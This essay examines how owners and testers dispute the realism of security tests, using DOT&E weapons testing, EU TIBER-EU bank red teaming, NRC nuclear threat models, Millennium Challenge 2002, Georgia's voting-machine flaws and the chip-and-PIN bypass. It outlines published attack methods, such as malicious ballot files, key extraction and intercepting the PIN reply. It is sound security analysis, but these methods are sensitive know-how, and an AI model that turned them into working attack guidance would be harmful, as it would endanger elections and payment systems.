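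In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to reduce its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, as Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* reported. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists authorised civilian posts by area, and the rows add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The Cyber Assessment Program fell from ten posts to five, then rose to nine. The breakdown may be incomplete, since Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives the earlier total as 126, of which 106 were filled.

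The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had merged or ended, and DOT&E dropped others because it decided that they no longer needed oversight. The military services' own test organisations carry out the testing, so a programme can still be tested after DOT&E stops overseeing it.

GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced DOT&E's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had to cover more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. The staff have an interest in saying so, but Congress has little other information. Congress had ordered DOT&E to report within 60 days on how the changes affected testing, but DOT&E still had not done so in May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push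 to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). POGO, a watchdog group, says DOT&E has also removed links to 25 years of its annual reports.

In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing more generally, including involving testers earlier in planning. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and disagreed with one. In its 2026 review GAO made no formal recommendations, but asked whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee weapons on a fast-track acquisition route. DOT&E's formal mandate does not cover these weapons, so if officials on such a programme dismiss a test as unrealistic, the mandate does not ensure that DOT&E will tell Congress about the flaw it found.

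## The case for agreeing what counts as realistic before the test

Pentagon officials complained about their testers' access after the testers had broken into the weapons. By then, each side had a reason to prefer a definition of realism that favoured its own position. Some regulators therefore want the system's owner and the testers to agree on the threat model before the test, when neither knows what it will find. An owner who has agreed in writing that attackers may hold a stolen password cannot easily object later that the testers had one.

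The European Union has written this idea into law for banks, and the United States has applied a version of it to nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. The nuclear case suggests that agreeing early may only move the dispute to the meetings where people draft the threat model.

### How European banks agree on an attack

The European Central Bank (ECB) published its framework for such tests, called Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming (TIBER-EU), in May 2018 (ECB, *TIBER-EU Guide*, 2025). The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on the computer systems of financial firms, now requires significant institutions to run such a test at least every three years, according to a law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which mirrors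 the ECB's method, sets out the detailed duties, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains how to carry out those duties.

The duty applies to large firms, such as globally important banks, stock exchanges with a big enough market share, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. The authority in charge of testing can exempt a firm whose risks do not justify a test, and can add other firms.

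A test begins when the authority notifies the bank. The bank sets up a small control team to manage the test and keep it secret from nearly everyone else, including the blue team, which defends the bank's systems. People who know about the test refer to it by a code name where they can. The secrecy serves the same purpose as the unannounced tests that NIST recommends.

The control team lists the bank's critical functions and has to explain why it leaves any of them out of the test. It also sets the "flags", the targets inside the computer systems that the testers will try to reach. The bank's management body approves this scoping document before the authority does, so the people who might later call the test unrealistic have already accepted its scope.

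An outside company then gathers threat intelligence, usually for about four weeks. It studies the bank as an attacker would, looking for leaked staff passwords, web addresses that imitate the bank's own, and information for sale on criminal markets. It also profiles the groups most likely to attack, including their motives and usual methods. It uses this material to write scenarios, which the ECB wants to reflect "what is realistic rather than theoretically possible".

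The head of the control team chooses at least three scenarios. The intelligence company's report must include at least one scenario that interrupts a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes confidential information. After the authority approves that report, the testers turn the scenarios into a plan, which both the bank and the authority must approve.

The attack lasts at least 12 weeks and takes place on the live systems that serve customers. All their defences are running, which largely removes the objection that the test left some out. Because the systems are live, a mistake could stop payments or destroy data, so the testers report weekly to the control team and the authority, and the head of the control team can suspend the test in an emergency.

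### What happens when the testers get stuck

When the testers cannot get any further, the control team may give them a "leg-up", such as a login, access to an internal network or information about a system. The plan lists in advance the leg-ups they may need and the deadlines for providing them. Any addition needs approval from the control team and from the test managers, who are the authority's own staff.

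The ECB says that, when giving a leg-up, the control team should not hand over access to a flag or switch off a security control. It also says that any information the bank volunteers should be something an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and no legal or ethical limits. This is roughly the line between fair and unfair help that the Pentagon's testers and officials never agreed on.

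The testers' report and the bank's summary for the authority must both record every leg-up. Suppose the testers spend five weeks failing to get into the network, receive an employee's login as a leg-up, and reach the payment system two days later. The record then supports two conclusions, that the outer defences stopped this team for five weeks and that an intruder who got past them would meet little resistance. The bank can take credit for its outer defences and still accept the second conclusion.

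The blue team learns about the test only after the attack has ended. The regulation then sets a series of deadlines.

| Step | Who is responsible | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Project plan, code name and head of control team | Bank | 3 months from the authority's notice |
| Scope document | Bank | 6 months from the authority's notice |
| Attack on live systems | Testers | At least 12 weeks |
| Report on the attack | Testers | 4 weeks from the end of the attack |
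| Report on the defence | Blue team | 10 weeks from the end of the attack |
| Joint replay of the attack | Testers and blue team | 10 weeks from the end of the attack |
| Summary of findings and remediation plan | Bank | 8 weeks from notice that the authority has assessed both reports |

In its report, the blue team lists the steps it detected, attaches the log entries, and assesses the testers' findings, so the defenders have a formal opportunity to object. In the replay, both teams go through the attack step by step and discuss what the testers could have done with more time. They also hold a cooperative exercise on weaknesses they found and, where relevant, on matters the test could not cover.

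The remediation plan must cover every finding. For each one, the bank describes the flaw and its root cause, proposes a repair with a priority and an expected completion date, and names the staff responsible. The bank must also state the risk of not making the repair, even if it would rather leave the flaw open. But the regulation sets no deadline for finishing the repairs.

At the end, the authority issues an attestation recording the test's dates, the functions it covered, the length of the attack and whether the testers were bank employees. It certifies that the test happened, not that the bank is secure. The ECB says that nobody passes or fails, and the Commission encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same bank during the test. Both measures give the bank less reason to dispute an embarrassing result.

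The procedure is carefully designed, but there is little public evidence of how well it works. The reports go to the authorities, so outsiders cannot check whether banks dispute fewer findings than other owners do or repair more of them. The bank also strongly influences the draft. It hires the intelligence company and the testers, proposes the scope and chooses the scenarios. The ECB allows it to consider past tests and the likely need for leg-ups when choosing. A bank that knows one old system is weak could try to steer the test elsewhere. The main safeguard is that the authority can refuse to approve the documents.

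### How the US nuclear regulator chose its attackers

Much more is public about how the threat model for American nuclear plants is drafted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes a "design basis threat", which describes the attack a plant must be able to defend against, including the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. The plant's owner writes a security plan to meet it. The NRC then tests the guards in force-on-force exercises, in which a mock terrorist team attacks the plant. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) examines how the NRC revised the design basis threat in April 2003, in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

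In the European system, each bank gets new scenarios for each test, whereas the design basis threat applies to every commercial plant in the country until the NRC changes it. It also limits what the owners have to pay for. The industry's trade group estimated that security improvements after September 2001 had cost more than $1.2 billion across all 65 sites. Since any weapon on the list can add to that cost, owners have a strong reason to argue about what the list includes.

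The NRC's threat assessment staff used intelligence reports and a screening tool to decide which attacker capabilities to recommend. They based the number of attackers partly on the size of terrorist cells around the world, and assumed that several cells would not combine against one plant as they had on 11 September. The same staff then asked the industry and other interested parties to comment on a draft.

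The industry objected to certain weapons, saying that some would be prohibitively expensive to defend against and that others belonged to an "enemy of the United States", against whom defence is the government's job. The second argument relies on a 1967 rule written with a possible Cuban attack on a Florida plant in mind. After meeting with the industry, the NRC staff decided not to recommend some of the weapons.

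NRC officials told GAO that the staff had changed the list because of further analysis of the intelligence and of which defences were reasonable, not because of the industry's objections. GAO concluded that the process had created the appearance of industry influence, especially because assessing a threat involves so much judgement. Danielle Brian, of the watchdog group POGO, told Congress that the audit detailed "inappropriate influence". GAO's evidence does not establish that, since the staff could have acted for both reasons, or could have found the industry's arguments correct.

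The commissioners who head the NRC then removed two weapons that their staff had concluded attackers could plausibly use. They judged that a private security force could not reasonably defend against these weapons, but they had no written criteria for what was reasonable. Officials told GAO that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. GAO replied that the lack of reviewable criteria had made the commissioners' decisions less transparent and possibly less rigorous.

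The commissioners may have been right about what guards can do, but the design basis threat combines a factual claim about which weapons attackers will have with a decision about which ones plant owners should have to pay to stop. A reader who finds a weapon missing from the list therefore cannot tell whether terrorists are unlikely to have it or whether somebody else is supposed to deal with it.

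An omission at the drafting stage can also do more damage than a dispute after the test. The Pentagon officials who called their tests unrealistic could still reconsider the findings. But if a threat model leaves out the one weapon that would have defeated the guards, the mock attackers never carry it, so the plant does well and the exercise produces no finding about the weakness.

Disputes during drafting have the advantage of leaving a record. GAO could compare the staff's first recommendations with the final list because they were written down before the industry and the commissioners changed them. When GAO followed up on its recommendations, it noted that the NRC had reorganised the process so that its threat assessment staff would complete an initial assessment before dealing with industry comments. By October 2006 the NRC was also proposing a tougher threat. The changes included attackers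 who split into several teams, arrive by boat, or combine a vehicle bomb with another assault (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

The NRC had held exercises at 20 of the 65 sites by November 2005 and said that the sites had generally performed well. GAO's auditors watched three exercises at two sites and thought that one site's ability to defend itself was "at best questionable". They also saw a lapse that may have let the guards learn the planned scenario beforehand, which would make even a well-chosen threat model of little use.

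### A war game whose rules changed

Both systems assume that the parties will keep to the agreement even if they dislike the result. Millennium Challenge 2002, a war game run by the US Joint Forces Command, is the best-known case in which a red team accused the organisers of breaking such an agreement. The game cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024), and involved about 13,500 people, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2002). The command ran it to assess its own concept of "rapid decisive operations".

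General William Kernan, the head of the command, told reporters on 18 July 2002 that the game was "free play" and that the opposing force could win (Army Times, reproduced in Fabius Maximus, *Recommended reading*, 2008). Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing force, Red. He struck first at the American fleet, Blue, with ships, aircraft and missiles.

Van Riper described what followed in a memo of 12 August, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon declassified in part in 2024. A retired naval officer judged from the computer model's results that Blue had lost major warships and amphibious ships. The model was then found to have wrongly prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, but correcting this saved only one ship. The controllers still ruled that Blue had lost just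 four ships, none of them a major warship or amphibious ship.

According to the memo, the controllers based their count on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise" (JTF means joint task force). General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the same reason more bluntly in an undated remark quoted by the website TableTap. He said that reviving Blue's forces after the first day would give the command 13 more days of experiment instead of leaving them idle. The war game was also tied to exercises by real troops, which could not wait for a new battle plan. In September, Kernan called the war game "first and foremost" an experiment, according to the blog post *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006).

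Van Riper objected to more than the refloated ships. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed him and gave orders to Red's staff. The controllers planned to switch off a Red air defence site near the route of an airborne landing, and later had Red's troops surrender on two of four islands because Blue could not assemble enough force to take all four. Van Riper wrote that Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy after 29 July, and that it was hard to see how anyone could use a scripted event to assess the concept.

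The officers had good reason to continue, but Van Riper reasonably disputed what the later days could prove. Reviving the fleet gave the defenders what the bank tests call a leg-up. A leg-up does not weaken the evidence if the final report still counts the first battle as a defeat and treats everything afterwards as practice. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* reports that the command's own review acknowledged the limits on free play. At the time, though, StrategyPage (2002) reported that the Pentagon insisted the organisers had scripted only parts of the game, to keep it moving, while Van Riper said that those parts had decided the outcome.

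He was a party to the dispute and saw the game only from Red's side, but in his memo he rated several of the restrictions as having only a minor effect. Some of his complaints concern rules in place before the first shot. Red had to justify each of its capabilities in detail, while Blue received weapons that did not exist yet. By his count, Blue fired 67 more missile interceptors than would have been available even if the first batch had arrived a year early. Red also could not attack American ships on their way to the region.

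The command therefore had a kind of advance agreement, but it had also developed the concept under test, written the rules and supplied the referees. According to War on the Rocks, Van Riper had complained about a similar game in 2001, in which the controllers declared all 21 of his buried missiles destroyed although Blue did not know where they were, and was assured that the next game would be honest. In a European bank test, by contrast, the bank can change the plan halfway through only if the authority's test managers also approve.

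### Attackers nobody agreed on

No agreement can list every attacker, and the NRC does not claim that its design basis threat does. It defines what a plant must be ready for, which is less than the worst possible attack. In 2003, less than two years after the September 11 attacks, the NRC gave attacks from the air as an example of a threat that private guards could not reasonably be expected to stop. It works with other federal agencies on attacks that exceed the plants' defences. This division of labour is sensible as long as someone has accepted responsibility for those attacks.

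A bigger difficulty arises when testers discover something outside the agreed model. In the hospital with the electronic painkiller cabinets, suppose the head of pharmacy and the testers had agreed at the start to imitate a dishonest nurse who has only her own code. On the third day, a tester finds the technician's login on a label inside a cabinet door. Under the agreement this does not count, yet any nurse who opens that door can read the label. The test has shown that the agreement was based on a wrong forecast of what attackers would have. An owner who rejects the finding as out of scope would be using the agreement to dismiss a realistic attack, which is what the agreement was meant to prevent.

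The European rules leave some room for such discoveries. Testers may improvise when they meet an obstacle, and one of the three scenarios may rest on a threat nobody has seen yet. The ECB calls this kind of scenario "scenario-X". If the parties did not plan one at the start, they can agree to convert an existing scenario during the attack. But if a bank chooses only three scenarios, at least two must still come from intelligence about known threats.

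Intelligence of this kind describes what attackers have already done or are preparing to do. The NRC added vehicle bombs to its definition of the threat only after two incidents in 1993, the bombing of the World Trade Center and a driver's intrusion at a nuclear plant. It increased the assumed number of attackers only after September 2001. Both revisions were reasonable at the time, but they followed the events that made them seem realistic.

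A new kind of system may have no past attacks to base a threat model on. Banks can learn from decades of robberies and frauds, but an AI model released last month has almost no history of attacks. Its threat model has to rely on analogy and on experts' opinions about what somebody might try, and the developer and the testers can disagree about those as easily as about a test result. A specialist intelligence company cannot resolve the disagreement if it has no attacks to report.

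The developer and testers can still agree on matters such as how long the testers will have, what help they will get, and which result would delay a release, without having to predict what attackers will do. A proposed severity scale for AI jailbreaks could help them agree on how to grade a finding. These agreements would not settle how likely an attack is, but they would require the developer to say before the test which results matter.

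## Whether real attackers could get the access testers were given

A system owner who says that no attacker could get the access the testers had is making a prediction that usually nobody can check. It could be checked in Georgia, where two computer scientists broke into one of the state's voting machines after a court let them study it. State officials replied that criminals would not have such an opportunity, but outsiders had already spent weeks with the same equipment in a county election office and copied its software.

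The machine is the ImageCast X, a touchscreen from Dominion Voting Systems (now Liberty Vote) that Georgia has used statewide since 2020. The voter picks candidates on the screen, and a printer produces a ballot showing the choices as text and as a QR code. A scanner counts the votes from the QR code, which voters cannot read. When officials audit a result by hand, they read the text.

### What the testers received and found

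Halderman (2023), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, describes the test in a blog post. The test arose from *Curling v. Raffensperger*, a lawsuit that voters and campaigners brought against Georgia's voting technology in 2017. In September 2020 the judge allowed the plaintiffs to examine a machine, and they commissioned Halderman and Drew Springall of Auburn University to do it. They received an ImageCast X voting machine and a scanner, both set up as they would be for a real Georgia election, along with the cards and passwords that poll workers use. They had to work under constant video monitoring and keep their findings confidential. They spent about 12 person-weeks looking for any way to compromise the equipment.

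The testers found weaknesses in nearly every part of the system that an attacker could reach. Without any secret information, they made a counterfeit technician's card that could unlock any ImageCast X in the state. They also showed that a voter in the booth could reach behind the printer and attach a small device that installs malicious software. This attack relied on a mistake in an update that Georgia had installed in October 2020.

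The most serious attack starts at the county election office. Before each election, county workers use a central computer to prepare a file that describes the ballot, then carry it to every touchscreen on USB sticks. Halderman and Springall found that a touchscreen would install any malicious software an attacker had hidden in this file. A single intrusion at the county office could therefore affect every polling place in the county, without the attacker needing physical access to a touchscreen.

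The secretary of state's office stressed that the testers had been given passwords. Halderman replies that testers routinely receive them, and that he and Springall did not need them because they found several ways around them. The NSA defended extra access in weapons tests by saying that it helps testers imitate a strong attacker. Halderman's answer is better, because if the passwords were unnecessary, it does not matter whether a real attacker could get them. But it does not address the testers' access to the machine itself, which they could study undisturbed for weeks.

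### What MITRE assumed

Through its lawyers, Dominion hired MITRE to assess the claims. For MITRE's *Independent Technical Review* (2022), a team reviewed the testers' report, 21 Dominion technical documents and Georgia's election rules over about six weeks in March and April 2022. The team had no voting equipment or copies of the testers' attack tools. It therefore assumed that the attacks worked as described, and asked whether anyone could use them to change the outcome of a Georgia election.

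The team sorted the attacks into six scenarios and rated the steps of each for difficulty, time, risk of detection and scale. In four scenarios, the attacker installs altered voting software on the touchscreens. In another, the attacker hides a tiny computer in a printer, and in the last, the attacker feeds extra ballots into the scanner. The team judged all six "operationally infeasible".

This verdict depends on normal polling-place procedures and on scale. Locks and seals protect the equipment, poll workers watch the scanners, and after the polls close staff compare the number of voters who checked in with the number of ballots. The team also found that five of the six scenarios affect only one device at a time, and therefore too few votes to matter.

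The argument from scale is good for statewide contests. Georgians cast about 5 million votes for president in 2020. An attacker would have to switch about 12,500 of them to overturn a margin of 0.5%, the largest at which a candidate can request a recount. MITRE assumes that each touchscreen prints 225 ballots. An attacker who switched a quarter of those would have to tamper with more than 220 touchscreens one by one without anyone noticing. The argument is weaker for a city council seat, which a few dozen votes may decide.

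The team rated the attack through the county's central computer as easy to spread, so scale does not rule it out. The team called this attack infeasible mainly because an attacker would need Dominion's software, equipment to practise on, an encryption key and a way into the county's files. But it states in a footnote that its assessment "assumes strict and effective controlled access to Dominion election hardware and software". It therefore assumed that access was effectively controlled, which was the main point in dispute, when assessing the one attack that could plausibly change a statewide result.

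The team gave grounds for the assumption in an appendix, which lists the compensating controls the team assumed were in place, such as locks, tamper-evident seals and records of who has handled the equipment, and cites the Georgia laws and rules that require them. But the team had no evidence from county offices about whether officials followed those laws and rules. It had adapted the list from measures that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, recommended in June 2022. According to Halderman, Georgia had not carried out CISA's recommendations a year later.

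MITRE also relied on risk-limiting audits, in which officials hand-check a random sample of paper ballots large enough to give a good chance of catching a wrong result. Such an audit would expose an attack that changed only the QR codes, because the printed text would still be correct. The team recommended making these audits standard. When the testers finished their report in 2021, Georgia required an audit of only one contest every two years.

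Even a thorough audit fails if the malicious software changes the text to match the QR code. Only voters who read their ballots could then notice. In a mock election that Halderman and his students ran on hacked machines, about 6% of participants reported the errors. If Georgia voters reported errors at the same rate, 12,500 altered ballots would lead to about 750 complaints across the state's 2,656 precincts, or roughly one for every three or four precincts. MITRE said it did not have enough information to judge whether this version of the attack could change an election.

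### The replies to MITRE

CISA checked the testers' findings and published its advisory on 3 June 2022, a month before MITRE's report. It listed nine flaws and advised mitigating them "as soon as possible". Halderman says this contradicts MITRE's verdict. The conflict is smaller than he suggests, because MITRE accepted that the flaws existed and disputed only whether anyone could use them to change an election result. An agency can reasonably recommend fixing a flaw even if it would be hard to exploit.

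In June 2023, two days after the court released the testers' report, more than 25 experts in computer and election security wrote to MITRE's chief executive to ask him to retract the review. Halderman also wanted a retraction. He argued that the whole analysis depended on the footnote about controlled access, and that everybody now knew from events in Coffee County that the footnote was wrong.

### What happened in Coffee County

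In early 2021, election insiders in Coffee County, Georgia, gave outsiders repeated access to the county's central election computer and voting equipment over several weeks. The outsiders copied the software and passed it on. The advocacy group Free Speech For People (2022) published a letter in which 13 specialists told the State Election Board that the copies had been sent over the internet to many people with no right to them. Those with access included people who had campaigned to overturn the 2020 election results.

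The secretary of state's office replaced the county's server, but the specialists pointed out that this did nothing about the copies. They asked the board to switch most voters to hand-marked paper ballots and to audit every contest. They also said they had no evidence that anyone was planning to hack an election.

The breach happened more than a year before MITRE began its review, so the assumption of strict and effective control was already false. The MITRE team may not have known about the breach, because the press confirmed it only in August 2022, the month after the review's date. State officials knew about it by June 2023, when they cited the review to show that the machines were safe.

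Attackers need access to prepare an attack and again to carry it out. A thief who wants to steal from a hospital's electronic painkiller cabinets could practise on a second-hand one at home, but would still have to get onto the ward. The court gave Halderman and Springall mostly the kind of access needed for preparation, and the Coffee County visitors obtained much of the same access.

| What the testers had | Whether attackers could get it |
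|---|---|
| A touchscreen and its software | Outsiders used Coffee County's equipment and copied the software |
| About 12 person-weeks | Anyone holding the copies has had years |
| Poll workers' cards and passwords | Thousands of poll workers carry cards, and the testers found ways around the passwords |
| Undisturbed use of the machine | A voter has a few minutes in the booth, but the Coffee County visitors had weeks |

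The encryption key is another obstacle to the attack through the central computer, and MITRE rated it as very difficult to obtain. But *Georgia still using tragicomically insecure voting system*, a post on Princeton University's CITP Blog, reports that all the voting machines in a county use the same key and that anyone can easily extract it from a poll worker's card. Copies were also in the Coffee County files and in election databases from five Georgia counties that somebody had posted online. The testers described the key as shared within "a given election", so a county might have a new one by the next election and these old copies may not be much use, but a current poll worker's card would avoid that problem.

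The attack still requires someone to get an altered file onto a county's central computer shortly before an election. The testers did not demonstrate this step, and Halderman's equipment list does not include a central computer. But the Coffee County visitors reached one with help from local staff. An outsider might not have needed that help. A later election director wrote in a 2021 memo that the county had kept its voting equipment in a room with an unlocked outside door.

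The breach is therefore strong evidence against most of the objection about access. Attackers could get the software, the equipment and the time to prepare, and in at least one county they could also have reached the computer from which the worst attack would start. The breach is much weaker evidence on whether they could have altered an election unnoticed, which also depends on how well officials test the machines and audit the ballots.

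### One lapse among 159 counties

Coffee County might look like bad luck, but MITRE's assumption has to hold in all 159 Georgia counties. Suppose that each county has a probability *p* of letting the wrong person get at its equipment between one general election and the next, and that what happens in one county does not affect the others. The chance of at least one lapse somewhere in the state is then

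1 − (1 − *p*)^159

If *p* is 1%, the chance is about 80%. If *p* is 0.1%, it is about 15%. To keep the statewide chance below 5%, each county would have to keep its own risk below about 1 in 3,100, which would be difficult for 159 local offices, some of them very small. One known breach among 159 counties is a rate of about 0.6% over the years since the machines arrived, and any undiscovered breach would make the true rate higher.

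The calculation treats counties as independent, although they follow the same state rules, use the same equipment and face the same political pressures. Halderman mentions related breaches in Michigan and Colorado, which suggests that some lapses have a common cause. If so, lapses would cluster. For the same average rate, clustering makes a period with no lapses more likely, and also a period with several. The calculation also uses a single value of *p*, although counties differ in size and in how carefully they store their equipment.

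A security lapse leads to an attack only if the person who gets in has the skill and a reason to exploit it, and most people who wander into an unlocked storeroom have neither.

What an intruder could do with one county's lapse depends on their goal. A single lapse is enough to prepare an attack, because software from one county helps an attacker plan against every county that runs the same version. Parts of 16 other states also use the ImageCast X, so an attacker might find a machine in well over 159 places.

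An intruder can use a county's central computer to reach only that county's touchscreens. In 2020, the average Georgia county had about 23,000 in-person votes. An attacker who needed to switch 12,500 votes would have to change more than half of them, and nobody would believe the result. The attacker would instead have to break into a very large county or several smaller ones, or wait for a closer election. A contest for a county office or a seat in the state legislature would be a much easier target.

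### Why the state put off the update

Lawyers for Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state, received the testers' report in July 2021. Dominion learned of the findings after a court order that December and wrote a new version of its software. The US Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems, approved it in March 2023, about 20 months before the presidential election. Raffensperger announced that Georgia would not install it until after that election.

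In *Raffensperger Update to MITRE Report* (2023), a statement from the day the court released the testers' findings, Georgia Secretary of State Raffensperger called the risks "theoretical and imaginary" and said that the state's security measures "mitigate all of them". Gabriel Sterling, his chief operating officer, argued that smart people with three months of unrestricted access in a laboratory can find a way to manipulate any system, but that the state's procedures made it extremely unlikely that a criminal could do the same in a real election.

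Sterling's claim about laboratories is fair, and MITRE began from the same assumption. Raffensperger also had reason to be wary of alarming claims about voting machines. Supporters of Donald Trump had falsely claimed for more than two years that manipulated machines had tainted Georgia's 2020 vote, even though the state had recounted the presidential ballots by hand.

The work involved could also be an argument for delay. Georgia had bought 33,100 of the touchscreens, and its October 2020 update, made weeks before an election, had already created one security problem. Halderman and Springall had no access to the new version, so nobody outside the company could easily judge how much it would help. Raffensperger's statement relies on the safeguards instead.

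The state planned to check each county's machines for unauthorised software changes. Halderman objected that the check relies on the running software to report on itself, so malicious software could return the expected answer. He also thought announcing the delay was worse than staying silent, because it let attackers know which flaws would remain in November 2024.

By calling the risks imaginary, Raffensperger went further than the MITRE review he cited. MITRE had called tampering technically possible and had been unable to assess an attack that changes both the text and the QR code, and its verdict depended on a level of control that Coffee County did not have. Raffensperger could have said that the flaws were real, that a rushed update carried its own risks, and that he accepted the remaining risk until a certain date. That would have been a risk acceptance in the strict sense, which the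 public could have judged.

MITRE, Halderman and the state agree that no evidence has emerged of anyone exploiting these flaws in an election. Where officials have compared the printed text with the count, as they did for the 2020 presidential race, this lack of evidence is some reason to think that nobody changed the QR codes alone. It is a weaker reason to rule out attacks that also change the text, because those would leave little evidence.

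### What has happened since

The lawsuit left open whether attackers could get the necessary access. In 2025 Judge Amy Totenberg ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown the kind of personal injury a federal court requires, so Georgia could keep its machines.

CITP Blog's *Ballot tabulation by uploading scanned images for OCR is quite insecure* (2026) quotes a 2024 state law that makes the printed text the official vote and bans counting from QR codes starting 1 July 2026. This would stop an attacker from changing the count without changing anything the voter can read, but it would not make the touchscreens harder to break into.

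The legislature never provided the money to carry out the ban, according to AJC's *Georgia election officials have no idea how to run elections after July* (2026). Thanawala and Brumback's *Georgia’s QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (2026) reports that some voting rights activists opposed a change so close to the midterm elections because they feared confusion at the polls. In a special session in June 2026, lawmakers postponed the ban to 1 January 2028. They also created a nine-person committee to recommend standards for a new system based on hand-marked paper ballots, according to AJC's *Georgia lawmakers punt fight over voting machines to 2028* (2026).

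The security update was also late. It had been delayed until after the presidential election, but in April 2026, well over a year after that election, CITP Blog reported that Georgia's touchscreens were still running the older, vulnerable software. That October, the executive director of the State Election Board asked the Trump administration to examine the machines and require new security measures before the midterms. Raffensperger's office had called the risks imaginary in 2023. But now his spokesman accused the board of trying to cause chaos and of ignoring the office's past requests to the legislature for money for upgrades, as Groves (2026) reported in *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines*.

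Georgians voted on the same machines in November 2026, but the state checked the results much more thoroughly than before. It raised the number of risk-limiting audits from two to 20, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia’s secretary of state touts vote audits ahead of midterms* (2026). Officials counted over a million ballots by hand and found a 99.98% match with the reported results, the local outlet Focal News reported in *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). A separate audit of scanned ballot images found 204 discrepancies among 4.2 million ballots. Only 14 of the discrepancies involved touchscreen ballots, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026).

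The hand count is good evidence that nobody changed the outcome of the audited contests through the QR codes alone. It also makes MITRE's argument about detection much stronger than it was in 2022, when the audits behind that argument covered few contests. An audit still cannot catch a touchscreen that prints the wrong name in both the QR code and the readable text, so for that attack the state still relies on voters to read their ballots and on counties to keep intruders out. The committee has until 31 January 2027 to make its recommendations, and a new secretary of state, Penny Brown Reynolds, will have to put the replacement system in place.

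## How much skill, time and money the attack needs

Georgia's officials argued that criminals could not get at the equipment, but banks could not easily argue this about payment cards, which thieves steal every day. When researchers at the University of Cambridge showed in 2010 that a thief could pay with a stolen card without knowing its PIN, the British card industry replied that the method was too complicated to be a threat. Fifteen months later, French bankers noticed that a gang was using the method.

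### Paying with the wrong PIN

Chip and PIN is the British name for EMV, the main standard for smart card payments. In *Chip and PIN is Broken*, Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues divide a purchase into three stages. First, the terminal reads the card's details and checks a digital signature to confirm which bank issued the card. The customer then types a PIN, the terminal sends it to the card, and the card replies that the PIN is right or wrong. Finally, the card computes a code from the purchase details, using a secret key that only the card and the bank hold. The bank normally checks this code before approving the payment.

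The weakness is in the second stage, because nothing proves that the reply about the PIN came from the card. The Cambridge team put a device between the card and the terminal that passed on every message except the one containing the PIN. The device answered that one itself with the standard code for a correct PIN. The card never received a PIN, so it continued as it would for a customer who signs.

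The bank approved the payment because no single party had all the evidence. The terminal's report lists only failed checks, and there were none. The card's report showed that the card had not checked a PIN, but the report is in a format meant for the issuing bank. The bank could read this report but did not know that the terminal had accepted a PIN.

The team used a $2 interface chip, a $189 circuit board, an $8 card reader, a laptop and a fake card with wires attached. They wrote that building the device took "only elementary programming and engineering skills". It worked in three real shops and with cards from every major British bank. The receipts showed "Verified by PIN". This mattered because banks often refused to refund theft victims on the grounds that the thief must have known the PIN.

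### What the card industry replied

The team had warned the industry in early December 2009, two months before publishing. Skinner (2010) quotes a spokeswoman for the UK Cards Association, the industry's trade body, as saying that "this complicated method will never present a real threat to our customers' cards". She added that the attack required a customer's card, and that a thief who had one could commit fraud more simply and with less risk. The association also said that neither the banks nor the police had evidence of criminals capable of it. The French bank card body GIE Cartes Bancaires had already said in January, in a statement Murdoch quotes in *Payment Security*, that the attack would be complex to carry out outside a laboratory because it needed highly sophisticated equipment.

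Other critics objected that the equipment was bulky and that victims soon report stolen cards. Murdoch and colleagues answered that criminals already hid miniature devices in shop terminals to copy cards, a harder job than blocking one message. In supermarkets and at money changers, a barrier often separates staff from the terminal, so nobody would examine the card or notice a wire running up a sleeve. A thief could also gain time by intercepting a replacement card in the post or stealing the victim's phone along with the card. And banks had introduced the PIN to stop people from using stolen cards, so they must have believed that thieves had time to do so.

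The team predicted that making the device smaller would be "mostly a mechanical challenge", well within the abilities of criminal gangs.

### The cards the gang made

In May 2011, GIE Cartes Bancaires noticed that somebody in Belgium was using about a dozen cards stolen in France a few months earlier. A court ordered a forensic investigation. Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues (2015), in *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results*, describe about 40 forgeries and call the fraud the most sophisticated of its kind to date. Ferradi's slides list 7,000 transactions in total and a net loss of under €600,000.

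The forger had clipped the chip from a stolen card, wired it to a programmable chip from a "FUNcard", a card popular with hobbyists, and put both into the body of a second stolen card. The forged card was 0.4 to 0.7 mm thicker than a normal one, and the name printed on it did not match the name on the chip. X-rays showed the stolen chip beneath the programmable one. The investigators then measured the card's power consumption during a payment and found that the programmable chip passed ordinary commands to the stolen chip but answered the PIN command itself, as the Cambridge device had done.

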